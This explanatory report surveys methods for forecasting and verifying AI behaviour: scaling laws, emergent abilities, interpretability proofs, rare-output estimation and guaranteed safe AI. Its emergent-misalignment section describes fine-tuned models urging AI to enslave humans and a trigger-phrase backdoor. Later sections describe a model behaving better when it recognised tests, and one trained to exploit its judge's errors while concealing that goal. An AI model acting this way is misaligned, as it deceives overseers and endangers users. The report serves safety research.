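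Alex Damian and co-authors explained in 2022 why the sharpness stays near the limit. When it rises just above the limit, the parameters start to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction. Because the loss isn't a perfect bowl, the swings also push the parameters toward flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Cohen and co-authors have since turned this into equations that closely match the path of the parameters in real networks. Simon and colleagues note that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Also, the best results are for training in which every step uses the whole data set, and large language models aren't trained that way.

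### A proposed mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues believe that such results will grow into a theory they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence.

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep network without nonlinear steps, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and real networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.
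2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity, much as a gas is easier to describe than its separate molecules.
3. Simple laws, such as the scaling law and the edge of stability, describe important overall quantities.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters, as μP does for learning rate and width.
5. Different networks often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

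The programme sensibly aims for average-case predictions rather than worst-case bounds, because the bounds from learning theory are loose for large networks. But averages over many parameters and inputs are predictable partly because individual peculiarities cancel out, and a dangerous answer to one unusual prompt may be such a peculiarity.

Simon and colleagues therefore suggest two modest ways theory could help with safety, neither of which would show that a particular model is safe. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that theory could identify the quantities worth describing. They also hope theory will give interpretability firmer foundations, for instance by showing when a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal values.

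*Quick Paper Review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, finds the case that some theory is possible stronger than the case that it would be useful. It counts μP as the notable exception, but adds that engineers could have found μP's rules by experiment or with simple toy models. That complaint seems weak, since a toy model like the one-unit calculation above is what an engineer wants from theory if it gives the right answer. The reviewer's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that learning mechanics doesn't try to discover what algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network.

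Simon and colleagues anticipate several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that deep learning's success is recent, experiments are cheap and sciences usually take decades to mature. This is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't help anyone who must decide whether to release a model this year. Another objection is that theorists understand only primitive systems. They answer that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. μP supports this answer, at least for the cost and stability of training.

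Simon and colleagues are less convincing in their reply to critics who say that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of training is too fine-grained to capture. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and say that all three are necessary. But physics has not made psychology predictable. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* makes a better comparison. Almost any substance can behave like a gas, but the load at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on details of that piece. Safety may similarly depend on details of the particular model, even if loss follows general laws.

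Other critics say that the explanation lies in the data, and Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is also needed. None exists yet. Even *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a sympathetic researcher in the field, reports finding no satisfying one. As a result, no theory can reliably calculate the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a realistic new data set, so developers have to measure them again.

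The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people to remain involved, and argue that human oversight needs a theory people can follow. Zhao and colleagues' forecasting experiment lends this argument some support. In one set of runs, a change in the code took effect only after the part of the curve that forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46 percent of the time. The models can evidently predict some effects of changes to training, but they are as opaque to people as the systems they forecast, and their correct forecasts don't provide an explanation that a person can check.

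Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, pursues a similar goal with different mathematics. During training, it mainly measures the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the region of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss $\epsilon$ falls. If the loss near its minimum is $\theta^2$, the region's size is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and the coefficient is ½, while a loss of $\theta^4$ is flatter and has a coefficient of ¼. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution. Researchers have tracked the coefficient through the training of small transformers with about 3 million parameters, and its changes marked stages of development that were only partly visible in the loss curve. In 2025 others estimated it for Pythia language models with up to several billion parameters and found that it closely follows how far a model can be compressed.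 The theory correctly gives the coefficient of deep linear networks, but its results on language models have mostly described changes after they happened, and it has not predicted a safety-relevant behaviour in a large model.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors reported that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Smaller models did no better than guessing, but accuracy rose sharply beyond a certain size. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), the scaling laws had not predicted these jumps. If the jumps are real, a developer could test every smaller version of a model for a dangerous ability and find nothing, yet the next larger version could have it.

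Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps in models' scores came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises only from 0.1 to 3 percent, but when $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the score jumps to 35 percent. A measure such as the probability of each correct token would have shown steady improvement.

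Other researchers replied that scoring doesn't explain everything. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Zhengxiao Du and co-authors, who found that some abilities appear once the training loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed suddenly at the same time while a small model was being trained.

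Schaeffer and co-authors showed that a model's score can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the model itself. This helps forecasters who know which smoothly changing quantity to measure and how it relates to the outcome. But sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because a computer attack with one wrong step may fail completely.

### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

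More recent studies have measured how often developers can forecast task performance in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, it fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

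The trends also depended on details that might seem minor. Changing the text used to measure loss could change which of two training datasets appeared better for a task. Two research groups trained models on the same collection of web text, but on a test of common-sense questions, one group's scores improved predictably while the other's rose and fell.

Krajewski and colleagues obtained much better forecasts by skipping the loss and predicting accuracy directly from training computation $C$. For a fixed ratio of data to parameters, they found that accuracy $Q$, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, follows

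$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose, for example, that accuracy $Q$ is 50 percent at one budget and 60 percent at ten times that budget. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 0.693 to 0.511, a factor of 0.737. Another tenfold increase should lower it by the same factor to 0.376, an accuracy of 69 percent.

The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems.

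*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, without assuming any formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard type of scaling curve.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Lourie and colleagues asked how often one simple kind of trend holds across other people's experiments, while Krajewski and colleagues controlled every detail of their own and extrapolated less than tenfold. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit because such scores were too noisy, and an ability that has not yet appeared would score in that range. Their result therefore suggests that developers can forecast the growth of abilities they can already measure, provided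 they keep their methods fixed.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits this reading. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But it also described a task on which its models had done steadily worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

An error of 2 percentage points is small for someone planning a product, but it is 200 times the failure rate in a claim that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. Developers can forecast rarer failures by extrapolating from a model's answers, but only after they have trained the model. The studies above also concern tests with right answers, and there is no reason to expect how readily a model deceives or helps a criminal to follow the same curve. That depends heavily on the training that comes after the model has learned to predict text.

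### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors reported that intuitions about the effects of that later training can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The replies did not warn the user, and nothing in the data mentioned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model never gave such answers to those questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time.

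In control experiments, models did not become misaligned when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the prompt included that phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the misalignment.

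The effect, which Betley and co-authors called emergent misalignment, occurs in more than one model and with training data other than code. The journal version of their paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, gives rates as high as 50 percent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

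Before publication, Betley and co-authors asked researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. No scaling law would have helped predict them, because a law for loss predicts how well a model will imitate its new examples. The model learned those examples well, and the problem appeared in its behaviour outside them.

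Later work partly explains this effect. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which made it much easier to study. Their group also trained models to give bad advice on one subject only, but had to penalise changes in the models' behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fitted the examples equally well with smaller changes to the parameters. This agrees with the broader observation that training favours simple solutions, since "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else". OpenAI researchers found related evidence in features inside their models that were linked to villainous characters.

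Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to avoid or predict the effect. They varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, but among the runs that learned the examples well, they found none that stayed better aligned than others that learned them equally well. They had more success with prediction, finding that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning gave some indication of how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

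This is a first step towards forecasting, although it concerns an effect researchers already knew to look for. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data still can't calculate which other behaviours will change, so it has to retest the model on subjects very different from those in the data.

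## Using a model's internal mechanism as evidence

Retesting a fine-tuned model shows how it behaves on the questions the testers thought of. Someone who knew how the model arrives at its answers could also predict what it will do on other questions, much as a programmer can read a program and tell what it will do with a number nobody has entered. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the features and computations inside it. Researchers have turned such explanations into proofs for very small networks. For the models companies release, they have only partial explanations, which can reveal a problem but can't yet rule one out.

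### A network small enough to understand

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks that the Center, a nonprofit working on the theory of AI safety, offers as test cases. One of them has only 10 parameters. It reads a number $a$, then a number $b$, and must pick the smaller. In a version that researchers built by hand, the network holds two internal values, which after both numbers are

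$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

The score for the first number is $h_1-h_2$, which always equals $b-a$, and the score for the second is $a-b$. The first number therefore has the higher score exactly when it is smaller. This argument covers every pair of numbers, so none need to be tested.

The trained network had the same pattern of positive and negative parameters but less tidy values. For some inputs, two coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000, so the network can be wrong when $a$ and $b$ are almost the same. The researchers used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. The calculation took a handful of steps instead of the tens of thousands of runs needed for random testing.

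### Features, circuits and interventions

In larger networks, single values are rarely this easy to read. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal values that correspond to some property of the input, such as being written in French. A feature is often a direction, meaning that a weighted sum of the values is high when the property is present. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out a task.

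A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers test their explanations by intervening. Suppose they believe that certain values in a language model represent the city where a landmark stands. They record these values while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and copy them into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, as they predicted, the result supports their explanation. Researchers also use ablation, which sets a component's output to zero or to its average value. If the component is irrelevant to the behaviour, as their explanation implies, performance should hardly change.

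An explanation can pass such tests on the inputs that researchers tried and still be wrong on others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to explanations that looked plausible but turned out to be incomplete or to correspond to nothing inside the model. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that a valid explanation should satisfy and ways to measure how far an explanation falls short of them, and applies both to a transformer that solves small logic puzzles. A stricter test is whether an explanation can be used to prove something about the model.

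### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. Running a model on every sequence proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence would multiply the computation by at least 64. A compact proof uses knowledge of the model's internal mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation.

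Each of these transformers has a single attention head, a component that gives every number in the sequence a weight and passes on their weighted mixture. The researchers found two circuits in it. One sets the weights, multiplying a number's weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The other raises the score of each number as a possible answer in proportion to its weight. For the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or 53 percent of the weight, so the model outputs 40. A single largest number never gets a smaller share than this.

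This account is incomplete, because it implies that the models are never wrong. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, although only about 1 sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers also slightly affects the weights, and the last number has a small direct effect on the answer. Removing the influence of order on the weights changed average accuracy only from 99.92 to 99.93 percent.

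A proof also has to cover these leftovers. Ordinary ablation replaces them with zeros or averages, but Gross and colleagues replace them with the values that would most reduce the model's performance. If the model still gets a sequence right with those values, it also gets it right with the real ones. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that differ in how much of the explanation they use.

The most successful shortcut works because attention produces a weighted mixture. The sequence 5, 12, 40, 23 is in a sense a blend of simpler sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 12, 12, 40, 23, which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. Gross and colleagues proved that a model that is right on all such simpler sequences is also right on the blend. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, at most about 262,000 of them, and it assumes the worst-case order for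 each.

Proofs that use less compute examine only pairs of numbers, so they must take the worst case of different parts of the model separately. The resulting bound can be far below the true minimum. Suppose one part adds $10y$ to a score and another subtracts $10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −10, which gives a bound of −10. The researchers reduce this gap by moving the predictable average of one part into the other before they take the minimum. In the table, this doubles the average bound for all 151 models.

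| What the proof examines | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs, with averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with further approximations of the weights and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 28.3% |

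The proof from combinations of three numbers takes about 4 million times less computation than the exhaustive one, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. Testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would support a higher bound, about 98.7 percent at 95 percent confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. But the proof's bound is certain, and its method extends to other distributions of inputs without new test data.

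The tightness of the bounds also indicates how well the explanation fits a model. The 151 models vary in how closely their attention weights match the explanation, and some match it almost exactly. Among proofs of the same length, those for models that match it more closely tended to give tighter bounds.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to settle a disagreement about networks that compute the result of reordering a few objects twice in succession. Two earlier research groups had published explanations of these networks that seemed valid but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount, contradicted each other. The new study turned those explanations and its own into proofs. Its explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs, and the study concluded that the earlier ones did not fully explain the networks.

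### Why unexplained errors accumulate

Gross and colleagues had trouble bounding how approximation errors combine, a problem that gets worse as models grow. The circuit that sets the attention weights is a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole product with its main pattern leaves only a small error. Replacing each matrix with its own main pattern also leaves small errors, but a proof must assume that these combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee vacuous. In the actual network the errors mostly don't build up like this, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why.

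*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows what depth does to such a proof. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the error bound after layer $l$, $K_l$ the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ the new error that the explanation of this layer adds. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

With an invented magnification of 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after 30 layers is over 10 million.

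That study tried to remove another bottleneck, the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task. It starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's internal values as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. A crosscoder does the same for many layers at once. The researchers showed how a proof could in principle be derived from any crosscoder, and applied the idea to a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They got useful bounds for single MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, but not for the whole model.

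Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together, because a proof can handle features with little computation only one at a time. By penalising such overlaps, the researchers raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the rewriting. They found similar trade-offs in other models whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. However, these results test only one part of a proof, and the complete proofs so far concern toy models.

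Newer work proves narrower claims to cover larger networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a mechanism observed on one input and proves that it also operates on every input within a bounded distance of that input. It does this for pretrained transformers, where earlier methods of propagating bounds became unmanageable after one layer. Like a robustness proof, such a certificate holds only near inputs that someone has already examined. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds provable guarantees to the automated search for circuits.

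### Estimates that do without proof

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has since pursued heuristic arguments, which are less demanding than proofs. In a heuristic argument, researchers estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters and assume that unexplained quantities are unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. For example, if 10,000 small errors each equal 1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, but if the errors are unrelated, the total will typically be around 100 in magnitude. The estimate is far more useful than the bound, but it can be wrong if the errors are related.

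The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what such reasoning could achieve with the example of a program that checks a model's outputs and reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together. If each condition holds once in a million runs, and the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in $10^{18}$ runs. A few million runs are enough to estimate the three rates, while observing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ runs. However, the estimate depends on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

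The Center therefore wants an estimator that receives an explanation of the network's structure, including any such connections. The explanation could be as long as the list of parameters and just as unreadable to people, since only an algorithm needs to use it. The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle, and hopes that developers could build up the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

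The estimator must also base its estimates on the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. Suppose it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets the output 1 each time, but nothing it has found in the network's structure explains this. A statistician would conclude that the network nearly always returns 1, but the Center's estimator would count only those 100 inputs and keep its previous estimate for all the others. This is reasonable if the network may behave differently on inputs unlike the sample, though it would seem perverse for an ordinary test.

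### Rare outputs, estimated and sampled

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early methods of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Spanish words or pieces of computer code, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose tokens whose true probability, measured with 4.3 billion runs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have found no cases.

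Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that are likely to produce the token, draw these more often than they naturally occur, and correct for this by giving them less weight. For instance, an input drawn 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a case. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other moves from one whole input to another by changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

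Another method does not require the rare output to occur in any run. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and splits the final internal values into two uncorrelated parts, which it treats as independent. Pairing each of the 65,536 recorded first parts with each of the second parts gives 4.3 billion artificial cases. If the rare output appears only when both parts are unusual, some of these pairings will produce it even if no real run did.

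Both versions of importance sampling, which search for bad inputs, beat this method, which reasons from the model's internal values. All three beat plain sampling. The version that finds combinations of tokens did best on the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on how tokens interact.

Wu and Hilton still think that studying a model's internal mechanism is worth pursuing, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. A secret trigger may be just as hard to find, and a heuristic argument would detect it only if the explanation included the trigger's mechanism.

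The experiments are far from a safety assessment. The inputs were random strings of independent tokens, and the output was a single token, which a developer could block. Harmful behaviour usually develops over a long answer or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define such behaviour as whatever a second language model classifies as harmful, but the estimate would then have to cover both models.

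How to score the estimates is also partly a matter of judgment. Wu and Hilton use a formula that gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules and a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. If there are nine stages and a tenth of the cases that reach each one pass it, the final probability is one in a billion, though passing any single stage is not rare.

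### Results for untrained networks

The Center's programme has had its clearest success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output, over random inputs, of simple layered networks with random parameters. The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the values passing through it, instead of running the network.

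For example, if the input to a single ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. In a whole network, the values are correlated and depart from a bell curve, so the algorithm tracks cumulants. These are a series of quantities that begins with means, variances and correlations and goes on to measure finer departures from the bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and gives a more accurate result.

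For a network of fixed depth and width $n$, Wu and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, their best algorithm reaches a given high accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. With the computation needed for a million samples, it can sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30 percent, while the samples themselves would have a 1 percent chance of including even one such event.

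The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has optimised it. More importantly, the algorithm works because the values inside random networks roughly follow bell curves. Training creates specific structure, and the finer departures from those curves, which the algorithm leaves out, may then matter most. The Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the explanation after every step of training, to be much harder.

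*AlgZoo* shows that even very small trained networks are hard to understand. The largest one that the Center's researchers believed they more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, about one 16-millionth the size of the smallest LLaMA2 model. It reads ten numbers and finds the second largest with 95.3 percent accuracy. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do, including one that holds roughly the largest number so far, ignoring the latest. Most of the others had too many connections to untangle, and the researchers could not estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. They published the network as an open challenge.

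If the estimates ever worked for large models, developers could use them to train models as well as assess them. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This requires a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, which again raises the problem of writing a specification. It also requires an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it, because training might otherwise exploit its errors and lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

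### Internal evidence before a release

Developers deciding whether to release a model today use cruder methods, which have occasionally changed how they interpret a test result. The best example involves evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had become more active during training, and found some that responded to scenarios that seemed fake or suspicious. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. It therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which the researchers could not have learned from its scores alone.

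An experiment that Samuel Marks and co-authors published in March 2025 suggests that access to a model's internals can help uncover a hidden problem. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated judge used in its training, even where it scored answers wrongly, and to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Because the successful teams had the training data too, the experiment doesn't show how much the internals contributed. It also tested only a fault that the organisers had planted.

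Both cases gave people a reason to trust a model less. Using the same methods to justify more trust is harder, because a search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a problem had one existed. Researchers can measure that probability by planting faults and counting how often the search finds them. But the result applies to faults like the planted ones, and a goal that arises in ordinary training could take a different form inside the network.

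### Full explanations or useful tools

Sparse autoencoders were for a time the field's main hope for explaining large models, but they have disappointed on practical tasks. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal values fitted to labelled examples, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, including on kinds of requests absent from the training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and co-authors compared the two approaches on more than 100 data sets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

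One likely reason is that the rewritten values lose information. In the crosscoder experiments on the story-writing model, putting the rewritten values back into the network preserved over 90 percent of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13 percent of the last layer's. Any explanation based on the list of features also lacks the information the list leaves out.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and co-authors argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of, and much less so for detecting known ones. Anthropic was searching for unanticipated concepts when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. This defence is fair, but it means that sparse autoencoders produce suspicions,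 which researchers then have to test by other means.

This stems from a disagreement about what interpretability is for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind called for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose problems on which they can measure progress and start with the simplest method that might work, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Others defend the goal of a full explanation. The Center shares that goal but does not seek explanations that people can read. It complains that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

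The ambitious side has the better argument about rare failures. An explanation that accounts for 99.9 percent of a model's answers may leave out the mechanism behind a failure that occurs once in 10,000. That omission matters if the purpose of looking inside the model is to learn about untested inputs, because the danger could lie in the unexplained part. Gross and colleagues address this by assuming the worst case for whatever their explanation leaves out, but this is also why their bounds are so weak.

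But the pragmatic side has tools that developers can use now. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work had informed the probes that guard against misuse in public versions of Gemini. They also found that existing probes performed poorly on conversations much longer than the examples used to fit them. A probe has access to more of the model than a text-only filter does, but distribution shift can still make it fail, so it needs testing like any other classifier.

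## From a property of the model to a claim about the world

Proofs, tests and studies of a network's internals all concern what a model computes, but whether its output harms anyone also depends on where the output goes and what people do with it. A chatbot's correct explanation of how to disable a smoke alarm can help a tenant who is replacing the battery or an arsonist. To prove a claim about harm, engineers must therefore also describe the model's surroundings mathematically.

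*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for any AI system that could cause serious harm. It compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three parts:

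- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The AI itself can remain unexplained. For example, a verifier can check each action the AI proposes and block any action it cannot prove acceptable.

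Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide if it worked, not by how feasible it is.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
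| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Ordinary test suites are at levels 1 and 2 of the verifier scale. A strong guarantee requires at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the range of possible cases the verifier has covered. One system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its sensors precisely and its users loosely.

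### A car approaching a crossing

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an automated car as one application. A much simplified version, with invented numbers, shows what each part might contain.

In the world model, the car's sensors register anyone on the road within 20 metres, the brakes take effect at most half a second later, and they then slow the car by at least 4 metres per second every second. A pedestrian may step out at any moment, and the proof has to cover every possible moment. This approach, called nondeterminism, is useful when nobody can justify a probability for what people will do.

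The specification is that the car stops before it reaches anyone who steps out at least 20 metres ahead.

The system consists of a neural network that drives and a short program that can overrule it. Near crossings, the program limits the speed to 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), and it brakes whenever the sensors register a person. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and braking rate $a$, the car needs a distance of

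$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At the speed limit this is $5+12.5=17.5$ metres, which proves the specification. At 11 metres per second the car would need 20.6 metres, and the proof would fail. The proof makes no assumption about the network that drives, because the short program overrules it.

However, the proof depends on the world model. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, so it would need 55 metres to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks the model's assumptions during use and switches to a backup controller when they fail. A backup that slowed the car to 5 metres per second before the crossing could stop it within 15 metres even on ice. The sensors are a harder problem, because they probably rely on another neural network to recognise people.

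The specification also doesn't cover someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, or a driver behind who runs into the braking car. A car that never moves would satisfy it, so the designers also have to require that the car reaches its destination.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that accounts for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Suppose the car takes ten steps a second and $\epsilon$ is one in a million. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 96.5 percent. To reach one failure in a billion hours, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 3 in 100 trillion. Confirming that by driving the car would take about 3 billion hours without an error, the same as for testing alone.

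The proof still helps, because engineers can check parts of the world model separately. They can measure braking distances on a test track, and they have good physical theories of friction. But they have no comparable measurements or theories for how people respond to a chatbot.

### What a specification leaves out

Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anyone without defining a pedestrian in pixels, because they can state the requirement for the whole car instead of for its image classifier. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the chatbot's network.

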